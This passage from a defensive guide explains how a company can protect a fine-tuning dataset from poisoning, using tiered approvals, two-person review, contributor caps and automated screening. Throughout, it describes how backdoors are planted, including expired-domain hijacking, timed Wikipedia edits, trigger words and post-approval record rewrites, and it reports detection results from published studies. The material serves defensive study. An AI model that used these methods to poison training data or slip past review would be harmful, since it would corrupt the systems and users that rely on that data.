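To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought some of the domains and logged the requests. They served no images but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Wikipedia's snapshots, which many datasets use, have a similar weakness. Wikipedia copies its articles on a published schedule and in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a false edit just before an article is copied. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the false edit permanently.

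These were demonstrations, but Carlini and colleagues also searched for real attacks that used expired domains. In one dataset they found a single domain that fitted the pattern, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, although they could inspect only a sample of its altered domains.

The example company's 2,000 public records are text, and a set of that size often comes as a single file. In that case expired domains would not matter, but a maintainer, or someone who had taken over the maintainer's account, could replace the file after the company had vetted it. The defence that Carlini and colleagues recommend works here too. The company computes a content hash, a short code that changes if the text changes, and compares it with the hash of any later download. A match proves that the text is the same as before, but not that it was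 clean in the first place.

### Text generated by other models

When a model drafts the records, anyone who can write to what that model reads can also influence them. If the model consults web pages, a stranger can hide an instruction in one and steer the draft. If it works from a prompt template, one edit can affect thousands of records. So the answer to the third question may be "all of them", even when only one employee runs the model.

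The drafting model can itself pass on a hidden bias through ordinary-looking answers, as in the experiments by Draganov and colleagues. An inventory should therefore record which model and version wrote each answer, and from what prompt.

The example company's list of sources has no separate row for generated text, but most of the sources could contain it. Contractors may use chatbots without mentioning it, and if a bot handles the support chats, a model wrote those answers.

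### Staff with write access

An employee who can edit the record store can bypass the checks on incoming data by changing a record that has already passed them. An outsider who steals that employee's password can do the same.

Changing very few records might be enough to poison a model. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a test in July 2026 by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer. She fine-tuned a downloadable model with ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Paxton-Fear controlled the training as well as the data, so an employee who could edit only the records might need to change more of them.

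INSS distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who typically insert obvious errors, from those recruited by a rival or foreign state to plant subtle ones. This is plausible and suggests that a company will mostly catch the less dangerous insiders. But motive and access do not show that employees have poisoned fine-tuning sets.

### How rare confirmed attacks are

Public records contain very few confirmed poisoning attacks of any kind. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data* lists three cases: the expired-domain research, Tay, and a 2020 incident involving VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. In the VirusTotal incident, somebody submitted many altered copies of one piece of ransomware in a short time. Some of the copies did not run but were still classified as the same ransomware. Neither Tay nor the VirusTotal incident involved a fine-tuning set for a language model.

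Reports from 2026 describe further activity but offer little proof. The OECD entry *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert industry that puts false data and backdoors into large models. Its summary is AI-generated and gives little detail, so it is weak evidence about fine-tuning in particular. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes attempts by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts, to get chatbots to repeat propaganda. Popular chatbots cite the network's sites, but this doesn't show that they were trained on them, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite pages outside its training data.

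Activists are also trying to poison the public text that AI companies collect. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial chatbots will be hard for them to poison, and that specialised systems with narrower datasets and fewer checks are more attractive targets. Many fine-tuning projects fit that description. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets can cause coding agents to run malicious code, which would give attackers a stronger motive than getting a chatbot to produce rude replies.

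None of these cases is a confirmed attack on a company's fine-tuning set, and nobody seems to know how often such attacks happen. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* found no incidence figure in any survey or analyst report it checked. Banerjee, in an essay on sabotage of AI systems, points out that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about, since victims prefer to keep quiet and attackers have no reason to advertise. The small number of known attacks is some reassurance about crude poisoning but hardly any about backdoors.

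### Ranking the example company's sources

Without attack rates, the company has to rank its sources by opportunity. The answers in this table are assumptions, like the record counts.

| Risk rank | Source | Who can write | Identity check | Most records from one person | Who can edit later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer chats (12,000) | Anyone with an account | Email address only | No limit | Support staff and log administrators |
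| 2 | Public dataset (2,000) | Strangers | None | Possibly all 2,000 | Its maintainers, until the company saves a copy |
| 3 | Contractors (5,000) | Ten people hired by a vendor | By the vendor | About 500 | The vendor's staff, until delivery |
| 4 | Own experts (1,000) | Five employees | By the company | About 200 | Anyone with write access to the record store |

Customer chats come first because they are both open to anyone with an interest in this company and the source of 60% of the candidates. An attacker who held ten chats a day would have 100 in ten days. Limiting records per contributor would slow the attacker down, though an email address is a poor way to tell contributors apart.

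The public dataset and the contractors are harder to rank. The people who wrote the dataset are anonymous and control both halves of each record, but they would have to guess that this company would use their work. Contractors know roughly what they are working on, and about 125 of one contractor's 500 records would end up in a randomly chosen export. They rank third because the company can trace them. If several contractors shared a login, or the vendor could not say who wrote which record, they should move up to second or even first.

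The company's own experts rank last among the sources of untrusted records, but their records still need checking. About 50 of one expert's 200 records would reach the export, more than some successful attacks needed.

Ranking by source also leaves out the people who can edit the record store, since they can change any of the 20,000 candidates, whatever the source. An attacker with access to the store would not need to submit anything, because rewriting 100 records that had already passed review would be enough. The company should list the people with this access by name alongside the four sources. The outside trainer can also tamper with records, but only after the export.

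## Setting up the tiers and the gates between them

The example company can't vouch for its customers or contractors, but it can decide what must happen to their records before the export. The basic path has four tiers: raw, screened, reviewed and approved. A workable scheme also needs two states outside that path, quarantined and withdrawn. Quarantined records have been flagged as doubtful by a check or a person and are held until somebody investigates. Withdrawn records are those the company has decided not to use, sometimes after approving them.

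### Moving a record

| Move | Who or what makes it | Evidence needed | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to raw | Intake program | A source on the company's inventory | Source, author, time of arrival, content hash |
| Raw to screened | Screening program | Every automated check ran and passed | Version of the checks, results |
| Screened to reviewed | A reviewer | A full reading | Reviewer, date, reason |
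| Reviewed to approved | A different person, the approver | A second reading and a complete log | Approver, date, reason, content hash |
| Any state to quarantined | Any check or employee | A stated doubt | Who or what raised it, and why |
| Quarantined to raw | An investigator who did not write the record | A written finding | Investigator, date, finding |
| Any state to withdrawn | An approver | A reason, such as a false answer | Reason, and every export that contained the record |
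| Any later tier to raw | The record store, automatically | The text no longer matches its hash | Old and new hashes, who made the edit |

Moving a record to a lower tier should be easy, because a mistake only causes some delay. A record that leaves quarantine goes back to the raw tier and must pass every gate again. If an investigator could send it straight to the approved tier, one person's judgement would replace all the checks, and quarantine would become the easiest way to get poisoned data approved.

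For automated checks, OWASP's *Development-time threats* suggests two thresholds, one for filtering out very unusual-looking records and a lower one for alerting a person. In this scheme, records that reach the higher threshold would be withdrawn, and those that reach only the lower one would be quarantined. Someone has to be responsible for the quarantined records. Otherwise they will probably accumulate until an employee releases them all at once to meet a deadline.

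The intake program can use the hash in a withdrawn record's log entry to recognise the same text if somebody submits it again, although changing a comma would defeat this check. The entry's list of exports shows which models trained on the record and may need retraining.

If somebody switches off the screening program for a week and records keep moving up, those records have the wrong tier and should go back to raw. SLSA's *Source*, part of a security framework for software, has a similar rule. After a control lapses, an organisation must establish the control's continuity again from a new version of the code, and it makes no claims about versions from before it adopted the framework. Records the company collected before it had tiers should therefore start as raw, even if it has already trained a model on them.

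### What the store keeps for each record

A contractor's answer about returning a kettle might look like this after approval. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How long do I have to return a kettle? |
| Answer | You have 30 days from delivery. Open your order and choose Return. |
| Source | Contractors, batch 12 |
| Author | Contractor 07 |
| Content hash | 7c1e…a93f (shortened) |
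| Tier | Approved |
| Reviewer | Employee 31 |
| Approver | Employee 18 |
| Approval date | November 18, 2026 |
| Reason | Matches returns policy, version 8 |
| Project | Support assistant |

The content hash covers everything the model will train on, which here is the prompt, the answer, and any system instruction. It leaves out the tier because that changes at every gate.

The source and author fields need protection too. Someone who could change "Customer chats" to "Own experts" might get a record easier treatment without editing its text. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes a similar attack on software, in which an attacker submits a change under somebody else's name, and recommends attributing changes only to authenticated identities. So the store should fill in the author from the login, and the approval should cover a second hash computed from the source and author fields.

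A reason such as "Matches returns policy, version 8" lets the company find every record that needs another review when version 9 comes out, which "Looks fine" would not. The text and its hash will be unchanged, but the approval will be out of date. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes a similar precaution for code, in which the site can cancel approvals if the version that reviewers compared a change against is no longer the right one.

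The project field prevents people from reusing an approval for another project. A record of insecure code might be fine for training a model to spot vulnerabilities, but it could cause the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found if it were used to train a coding assistant. SLSA likewise requires a new review when somebody moves approved code to a different context.

### Precedents from data engineering

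Data engineers have used staged checks like these for years. In the write-audit-publish pattern, a program writes new data to a staging area that ordinary users don't read. A second program audits it there, and only data that passes goes into the main table. Tabular's *Write*, a short guide to the pattern, compares it to testing software changes on a separate branch before merging them.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, compares write-audit-publish with a simpler approach called a dead-letter queue, which checks each incoming stream on arrival and sends good data straight to the main table and bad data to a separate queue. This is quicker, but when several programs write to the same table, their checks can become inconsistent. The example company could end up with four different sets of checks, one for each source, and an attacker would need to get past only the weakest. Write-audit-publish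 puts the checks in one place. Its main drawback is delay, which matters much less for an occasional export than for a live dashboard.

The medallion architecture also sorts data into stages. Databricks' *What is the medallion lakehouse architecture?* describes a bronze layer for data in its original form, a silver layer for cleaned and validated data, and a gold layer for data arranged for business use, often as totals and averages. The company should also keep untouched originals, because investigators will need them. But gold doesn't mean that anyone has vouched for the data, because a false record in a valid format could move from bronze to gold without anyone reading it.

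Engineers designed both patterns to maintain data quality, without assuming an adversary. The AWS example is a home monitoring system in which faulty devices or network problems can produce wrong readings. Its audit rejects temperatures outside −10 to 50°C, so it catches a reading of 105°C. An attacker would enter a false reading within that range, such as 24°C, and the audit would accept it. OWASP warns that standard quality checks help only somewhat against malicious changes and that AI systems also need different checks.

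Code review is a better model. Someone other than the programmer reads each change before it joins the main version. Teams use this to catch ordinary bugs, but SLSA's strictest level also aims to resist insiders. In *Your Fine-Tuning Corpus Is a Codebase. Stop Shipping It Through a Bucket*, Pan argues that companies should review training records the same way. He predicts that adding one reviewer will catch more problems than a team expects and slow the team down less. He gives no figures for either prediction, but the underlying argument is sound, since a few bad records can change a product as surely as a few bad lines of code.

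Code review can supply rules about who has to look at a record and when, but it can't guarantee that they will recognise poison. A reviewer can trace what a line of code does and run it, but nobody can tell from reading a record what training on it will do to a model, as the outdated bird names showed.

### Exclusion by default

The export program should select only records whose tier is approved. If it instead selected every record that no check had flagged, a screening failure could let poisoned records through. Suppose the screening program crashes halfway through the 12,000 customer chats. The other 6,000 have no flags, so the export program would treat them as clean. If all 100 poisoned records were in the chats, about 50 would have skipped screening. An attacker might even cause this on purpose with a record that the checks can't read. Under exclusion by default, an unreadable record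 stays raw and isn't exported.

Saltzer argued for this default in a 1974 paper on protecting information in a shared computer system, reasoning that "in a large system some objects will be inadequately considered". The choice also affects whether people notice a bug. Somebody will complain about a short export if a bug keeps approved records out, but a file that has let unchecked records in looks complete, so nobody has a reason to open it.

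The company will lose some good records because nobody read them. That loss is acceptable because the company has 20,000 candidates for 5,000 places.

### Nobody approves their own records

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes separation of privilege among its design principles, the idea that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. SLSA's version for code requires two trusted people to agree to every change, so a change needs one reviewer besides the author if the author is trusted and two if not. For the example company, that means one other reader for an expert's record and two for anything from customers, contractors or the public dataset.

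Without this rule, an expert who had turned against the company, or a thief with an expert's password, could submit 200 records and approve them all. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* describes a real software case in which a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected funds to themself. A second reviewer could have caught the change.

The rule has to cover editors as well as authors. BoostSecurity's *SLSA dip at the source of the problem* describes a reviewer who adds bad code to a colleague's proposal and then approves the result. With training records, a reviewer could "correct" a contractor's answer and then approve their own change. The store should treat anyone who changes a record's text as an author of that record.

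The approval rule also has to apply to people rather than accounts, because one person can have several accounts. SLSA's examples include a person who proposes a change from a second account and a person who controls an automated account that can submit or review code. An employee who runs the model that drafts records, or who can change the screening program without anyone else's approval, should not approve records that pass through that model or program.

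A bad record can still get through if two employees conspire or if an honest approver clicks without reading. SLSA has no remedy for careless approval. To counter collusion, it suggests adding more reviewers or more senior ones, but warns that each addition helps less than the one before.

### Approval of an exact text

When an approver signs off on a record, the log stores the hash of the text they saw. The export program computes the hash again before it copies the record. If the two hashes differ, the record returns to raw and loses all its approvals.

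If approvals applied to a record's ID rather than its contents, an employee with write access could wait until the night before the export and rewrite 100 approved records. The log would still show two genuine approvals for each. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* calls the equivalent in software a just-in-time attack and rates the missing safeguard as low severity. That rating would be too low for training records, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights the way a programmer can later find bad code by reading it.

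SLSA's *Source* includes example controls, one that revokes every approval after any change and another that requires reviewers to see exactly what changed since the last reviewed version. The company should also show reviewers the full record, because a single added word can be a trigger and may look harmless in a list of small corrections.

Fixing a typo in an approved record then requires two more readings. To keep this rare, the company should finish its routine clean-up, such as removing customers' names and converting file formats, before anyone reviews the records. A program that tidied the text after approval would cause thousands of hash mismatches at once, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

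Hashes also don't protect against someone who can replace both the text and its stored hash, so the approval log has to be kept where people who edit records can't write to it.

### Who can write to the approved store

Contributors' tools should be able to write only to the raw area. A single program copies records into the approved store after finding the required approvals in the log. This follows OWASP's advice to keep training data in separate areas and give people access only to the areas they need.

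Pan says many labelling vendors have a worse arrangement, in which their tools save each label directly into the storage that the training process reads. A contractor could then bypass the other rules by uploading a record with its tier already set to approved. Pan recommends separating the right to label records from the right to add them to the training set.

Somebody still has to administer the copying program. SLSA gives the example of an administrator who switches off the review requirement, makes a change and switches the requirement back on. The company should require two people to change the program's settings, and it should record every change in a log that the administrators can't edit.

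### Caps per contributor

None of these rules stops a customer from submitting 100 well-written records under their own name. A cap limits how many records the company accepts from one contributor. If the cap is c, an attacker who wants to place n poisoned records needs n/c accounts, rounded up. Placing 100 records therefore takes five accounts with a cap of 20, or 50 accounts with a cap of 2.

The cost of the attack is then roughly

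cost = ⌈n/c⌉ × k

where the brackets mean rounding up and k is the cost of one more identity that the company will accept as a different person. The example company checks only an email address, so k is close to zero and a cap of 20 might delay an attacker by ten minutes. If the company accepted only chats about paid orders, and the cheapest order cost $10, five accounts would cost $50 and 50 would cost $500. That is still cheap for a commercial rival, but every order also needs a payment method and a delivery address, which could reveal that 50 customers were the same person.

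A cap of 20 records doesn't make an account harmless, since 20 poisoned records have sometimes been enough to plant a backdoor. The company would do better to cap customers at 2 or 3 records each.

Applying the same cap to everyone would backfire. With a cap of 20 records, ten contractors could supply 200 and five experts 100. Nobody knows who wrote the public dataset, so it is safest to count it as one contributor, which adds 20. These sources total 320 records, so the other 4,680 in the export would have to be customer chats. Customer chats, the riskiest source, would go from 60% of the candidates to 94% of the training data.

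The company should therefore set tighter caps for contributors whose identities it is less sure of. It could allow 200 records from each expert, 250 from each contractor and 2 from each customer. Even without the public dataset, it would then need only 1,500 chats, from at least 750 customers.

A contractor with 250 records could still plant a backdoor. The cap mostly limits the damage a contractor can do, and the company depends on its readers and on being able to trace the work. Pan advises asking vendors to name the individual responsible for each batch and to let the customer revoke one annotator's contributions. In this scheme, the company can do that by searching the author field and withdrawing all of that annotator's records at once.

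### Two, three or four tiers

Every extra tier takes time. The table compares three designs for the example company, which has 100 poisoned records among 20,000 candidates. It assumes that screening stops 60% of poisoned records and that each reader stops 70% of those they see. It also assumes the readers' mistakes are independent and nobody rejects a clean record. The 60% and 70% rates are invented, and real ones could be much lower.

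| Tiers | Gates | Poisoned records that pass | Expected number in a random export | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two: raw, approved | One reader | 30 | 7.5 | About 5,000 |
| Three: raw, screened, approved | Screening, one reader | 12 | 3.0 | About 5,000 |
| Four: raw, screened, reviewed, approved | Screening, two readers | 3.6 | 0.9 | About 10,000 |

Three tiers are better than two, because a program does the extra work and people do hardly any more reading. Two tiers make sense only for a very small dataset, perhaps a few hundred records that employees wrote themselves.

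The case for a fourth tier is less clear-cut. At a minute per reading, it raises the human work from 83 hours to 167, but it gives the company more protection against a better attacker. If someone placed 500 poisoned records and made them attractive enough that every survivor was exported, three tiers would let through 60 and four would let through 18. Sixty would be more than enough for many backdoors, while 18 is just under the lowest number that worked for Souly and colleagues on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

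That margin depends on the second reader noticing things that the first one missed. If both readers miss the same records, four tiers let through just as many as three tiers do, at twice the price. The company could instead have the approver look at records in groups, such as all the answers about delivery, which takes less time and might reveal that too many of them recommend the same courier. But then only one person would have read each record closely, which doesn't meet the two-person rule for text by strangers. Since most of this company's records come from strangers, four tiers with two close readings seem worth the money.

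### Fast lanes for trusted sources

A fast lane lets records from a trusted source skip part of the process. The two-person rule already allows a modest one, because an expert's record has a trusted author and needs only one reading by somebody else to go from screened to approved. If the company used all 1,000 of its experts' records, this would save about 17 of the 167 hours.

Waiving review for some submissions is risky because attackers can choose to use the exempt route. SLSA gives the example of a software team that requires review for everything except documentation. An attacker disguises a malicious program as a help file, and nobody reviews it because the policy exempts it. SLSA advises removing such exceptions. A company that waived all review for its experts would similarly give attackers a reason to steal an expert's password.

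Records in the fast lane should still go through every automated check, and the expert should never be the only person to read them. The company could also give a random tenth of them a second reading, which would take less than two hours.

Automated sources don't belong in a faster approval tier, however reliable they seem. SLSA allows permanent exceptions for some trusted programs, such as those that move code from one place to another, provided that no single person can influence how the program behaves. A model that drafts records doesn't meet that condition if it reads web pages or customers' messages, because one person could use that text to influence what it writes.

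### Serving a doubtful record by retrieval

Sometimes a reviewer doubts a fact in a record. Suppose a contractor's answer gives a courier's delivery time to remote islands as three days, and the reviewer can't tell whether this will still be true next month. The company can keep the record out of training and put the delivery time in the assistant's document store, where an employee can correct it without retraining the model.

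OWASP recommends applying the same security controls to a retrieval document store as to training data, because the store also controls the model's behaviour. Anyone who can edit the store can change the assistant's answers immediately, without waiting for the next export.

The store is also the wrong place for text that might be malicious, because a hidden instruction in a stored document would act as a prompt injection whenever a customer asked a related question. The company should therefore never copy a quarantined record into the store. Instead, an employee should check the fact with the courier, write a new entry and give it an expiry date.

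Many records can't be replaced in this way because they teach the assistant how to behave, for example how to calm an angry customer or when to pass a complaint to a person. If the reviewers still have doubts about such a record after investigating, the company should withdraw it.

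## Automated screening

The 60% catch rate assumed so far for the screening program was a guess. In published experiments, the same kind of check has caught every poisoned record in one dataset and almost none in another, because the catch rate depends heavily on what the attacker did.

The company should run the cheapest checks first, so that the expensive ones have fewer records to process.

### Format and duplicate checks

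A format check applies fixed rules to the text of each record. It can flag an empty answer, invisible characters, or a link to any site other than the company's own. It takes seconds to run on 20,000 records, and a rule written for a particular job can be surprisingly effective. For example, a support assistant has no reason to send customers to an outside website, so a record that teaches it to do so will fail the link rule however well written the rest of it is.

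General-purpose rules do much worse. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the filters that developers use to clean pretraining data on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to programs that collect training data. Human readers found defects in 66.5% of a sample of its code, mostly broken logic and misused software functions. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a public set of filters, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Of the sampled code that passed, 65.2% was defective, so filtering barely reduced the share of defective code.

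The filters removed more of the service's prose, but for the wrong reason. Most removals came from one rule that requires most words to contain a letter, which real technical documentation failed even more often. Zhang and colleagues also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, pairing each poisoned text with its clean original. The pass rates of the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

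For duplicates, a content hash finds exact copies. To find near-copies, a program can compare the sets of words A and B in two records:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. "You have 30 days from delivery" and "You have 14 days from delivery" share five of their seven distinct words, so J is 0.71. These near-copies contradict each other, and somebody should find out why.

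Duplicate checks stop an attacker who submits the same record repeatedly, but not one who can generate new text. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, and 98.0% were unique.

### Unusual words and improbable text

A word-frequency check counts how often each word w appears in the candidate records and in a reference set that the company trusts:

r(w) = n_candidates(w) / n_reference(w)

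If a word never appears in the reference set, the program treats its count there as 1 to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose an attacker uses "marigold" as a trigger in 100 records, and a reference set the same size as the candidate set contains the word twice. The ratio is 50, and the check flags every record that contains the word. Suppose instead that the attacker uses no trigger and adds 100 recommendations of a courier that the reference set mentions 500 times. The candidate set then contains about 600 mentions, the ratio is 1.2, and the check flags nothing.

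Draganov and colleagues tried this check on a known backdoor whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". It caught all the poisoned records and flagged no clean ones. On a separate clean dataset, it wrongly flagged 3.6% of records. It caught none of the records in another poisoned set, about Israeli dishes, even though the researchers had tuned it to that attack. Word counts are little use against records that look harmless individually.

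Another cheap check uses a small language model to measure how improbable a text is. The measure is called perplexity, and for a text of T words it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | earlier words))

A perplexity filter flags the records with the least predictable text, so it can catch poison that adds an odd word to a normal sentence. But poison is often ordinary text. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the median poisoned prompt had a lower perplexity than the median clean one in all three tasks. With false positives capped at 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned records in one set and none in another. Poison Fountain's prose was also more predictable than curated web text, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42.

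The same study tested a filter that partly trains a model on the suspect data and flags the records whose answers still have a high loss. In two of the three tasks, every poisoned record had a lower loss than every clean one, so the filter flagged clean records first. This fits the toy backdoor, whose poisoned records all follow one simple rule that the model learns quickly. Flagging the lowest losses instead would have worked almost perfectly in those two tasks. But a support assistant's data is full of stock replies such as "You're welcome", which a model also learns quickly, so flagging low losses would catch many clean records.

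### Outliers among embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts about similar things have similar embeddings. An outlier detector scores each record by how far its embedding lies from the others, for example by the average distance to its nearest neighbours. It can find off-topic text, such as a political rant among questions about kettles. But a biased answer about delivery doesn't stand out among a thousand honest answers about delivery, because its embedding is similar to theirs.

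Furukawa and Oprea tested automated screening on a mix of 5,040 clean records and 100 poisoned ones, which they had designed to make a model leak other contributors' data. They ran each of three anomaly detectors on the prompts, on the answers and on both together, and they also asked a language model to judge the records. Five of these ten tests caught no poisoned records.

They summarised each setting with a score called F1, which combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of flagged records that are actually poisoned. Recall, R, is another name for the catch rate. Then

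F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and catch rate are both high. The best setting used a detector called CVDD on the answers alone. Its precision was 0.369 and its catch rate was 0.388, for an F1 of 0.378, so it missed most of the poison and most of its flags were wrong. Another setting found 40% of the distinct poisoned prompts, but only 2% of its flags were right, which gave it an F1 of 0.038.

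A real company would probably do even worse with the same detectors, because it would not know what share of its records were poisoned. Furukawa and Oprea knew that about 2% were, so they set the detectors to flag 2% of the records.

Some methods look for suspicious groups instead of isolated records, on the theory that poisoned records resemble one another. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one called CUBE, which groups records by how a model represents them internally. CUBE caught at least 98% of the poisoned records when these made up a tenth of the data. But on datasets with no poison, it still discarded 27% of the records on average, and 43% in the worst case. At the average rate, the example company would lose about 5,300 good records.

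### Review by a language model

A language model can read every record and answer questions about it. At 300 tokens each, 20,000 records come to 6 million tokens. Processing them costs far less than paying people to read every record, which would take 333 hours at a minute each.

Draganov and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5.1-mini, to screen the data in two steps. The model first read 1,000 records and listed any suspicious themes, then went through the whole dataset and removed the records that matched them. It caught every record of the "BadMagick" backdoor, with a false positive rate of 6%. Some of those false positives were useful because they contained bad behaviour, though not the trigger. On clean data, the false positive rate was 7.8%.

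The reviewer does much better with a description of the attack. Given a full description, it caught every poisoned record about Israeli dishes, all of which the word-frequency check had missed. A company rarely has such a description, though it might after a security researcher publishes an attack or after the company finds one poisoned record in its own data.

General questions about quality are less useful. Furukawa and Oprea tested a judge that checked whether each record suited the task, answered the prompt, and respected safety and privacy. It caught 4.1% of the poisoned records, and 1.7% of the records it flagged were poisoned. Since 1.9% of all records were poisoned, flagging records at random would have worked about as well.

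Language models also miss plain errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the definition of a defect that their human readers had used on the Poison Fountain sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. Stronger models will presumably close some of this gap, because the errors are detectable.

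Many companies already use a model to keep the best-written records, which is a reasonable way to choose training data but a weak defence against poisoning. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that selecting for quality removes many openly harmful records but can keep well-written ones that weaken a model's safety. One quality scorer that Zhang and colleagues tested would have kept 42.6% of Poison Fountain's prose but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

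The company would do better to have the reviewing model extract facts that a program can count. Suppose 1,200 clean candidates concern delivery and 5% of them, or 60, recommend a certain courier. If the 100 poisoned records all recommend it too, the total is 160 out of 1,300, or 12%. Random variation around 5% would rarely take the total above about 80, so the excess is obvious even if no single answer looks wrong. The company needs a rough idea of the normal rate, which it could get from its experts' records or from older chats.

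The records can also contain prompt injections aimed at the reviewing model. The company should give that model no tools and accept only a fixed set of answers from it. A program should flag any record that appears to contain instructions to a reviewer on how to vote.

### Predicting what a record would teach

The most compute-intensive checks use a model's weights to estimate the effect of training on a record. They could in principle find poison that isn't visible in the text.

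One approach starts from persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025 and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes. To get a vector v for a trait such as malice, they prompt a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and compare the model's internal activity in the two cases. The vectors predicted how a model's personality would shift after narrow fine-tuning. To screen record i, a company could compute

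sᵢ = (h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)) · v

where h is the model's internal activity, yᵢ is the recorded answer and ŷᵢ is the answer the model would have given anyway. A high score means that the recorded answer pulls the model towards the trait. This could help against emergent misalignment, but somebody has to think of the trait first, and few people would build a vector for liking a particular courier.

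Influence methods estimate a record's effect on a chosen behaviour. If f(θ) measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of recommending the courier, then one training step on record i changes it by roughly

Δf ≈ η ∇f(θ) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

This follows from the earlier formula for how a record changes the weights. The result is large if the record pushes the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. Influence functions are a more careful version. They estimate, without retraining the model, how its output would change if someone added or removed a training example (*IF-GUIDE*, 2025).

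*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to identify records that made emergent misalignment more or less common. Filtering by these scores worked better than filtering by a rubric that rated how wrong and how assertive each answer was. The researchers couldn't explain what the influential records had in common, so a reviewer given a list of them might see no reason to reject them.

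Influence functions are slow, but Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) found in *Concept Influence* that simple probes of a model's internal activity performed about as well and ran more than ten times faster. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) amplifies signals in a model's internal representation of a dataset to predict the biases that training on it would cause, using about 20% of the computing time needed to train and test the model. A warning about a whole dataset doesn't identify the bad records, although the company could test each source separately. Separate tests might miss backdoors that work only when the poison is mixed with clean data, as in the experiment with German number lists.

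Zhao and colleagues developed a check that doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted behaviour. For each record, their method computes the gradient for the model's output layer, which is a large matrix, and breaks it down into separate directions. The strengths of the 16 strongest directions, divided by their total, give 16 fractions pⱼ. The record's score is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The proposed explanation is that a clean record mostly reinforces directions the task already uses, while a poisoned record also has to connect the trigger to the attacker's answer, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

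The method caught every poisoned record in all 16 combinations of four kinds of backdoor and four question-answering datasets. It also caught them all when the attacker knew the method and tried to disguise the signal. Each record took 20 to 50 milliseconds on a large graphics processor, so 20,000 records would take 7 to 17 minutes. On one dataset, over 40% of the records it flagged were clean, but that error rate would be easy to tolerate.

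These results are excellent, but the attacks were easy to detect. In every attack, the poisoned answer invited the user to click on a malicious link, so the rule about links would have caught the same records with almost no computation. Nobody has shown that the gradient method would catch a subtle preference for one courier.

All the methods that look inside a model also need its weights. A company that tunes a proprietary model would have to run the checks on an open one, and the results may not apply to the model it tunes. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, the most influential records differed from model to model, and the overlap was not clearly greater between models from the same family.

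### Measured catch rates

| Check | Poison in the test | Catch rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency (Draganov and colleagues) | Backdoor with a made-up trigger word | 100% | 0% |
| Perplexity (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | Poisoned multiple-choice questions | 2.8% | At most 5% |
| Outlier detector, best setting (Furukawa and Oprea) | Records designed to cause leaks | 38.8% | About 1.3% |
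| Language model (Draganov and colleagues) | Backdoor with a made-up trigger word | 100% | 6% |
| Language model (Furukawa and Oprea) | Records designed to cause leaks | 4.1% | About 5% |
| Gradient check (Zhao and colleagues) | Four known kinds of backdoor | 100% | 2.8% on average, on clean data |

These rates depend more on the type of poison than on the price of the check. A free word count and an expensive language model both caught all the poison with the made-up trigger, but only the word count had no false positives. The language model was nearly useless against poisoned records that resembled the rest of the data. Draganov and colleagues also found poison that survived every data-level check they tried. The assumed catch rate of 60% is therefore too low for a clumsy attacker and probably too high for a careful one.

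### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose screening catches 60% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The example company has 100 poisoned records and 19,900 clean ones, so screening flags 60 poisoned records and 995 clean ones. Only about 6% of the 1,055 flagged records are poisoned, and screening misses the other 40 poisoned records.

In general, if a share π of the records is poisoned, the catch rate is c and the false positive rate is f, then the share of flags that are right is

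P = cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π))

When only 0.5% of screened items are poisoned, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on the false positive rate than on the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 100% would increase that share only from 6% to 9%. At a catch rate of 60%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.3% for half the flags to be correct.

The formula also shows why a published precision doesn't apply to another company's data. CVDD's precision was 37% when about 2% of the records were poisoned. Poison is a quarter as common in the example company's data, so the same catch rate and false positive rate would give a precision of about 13%.

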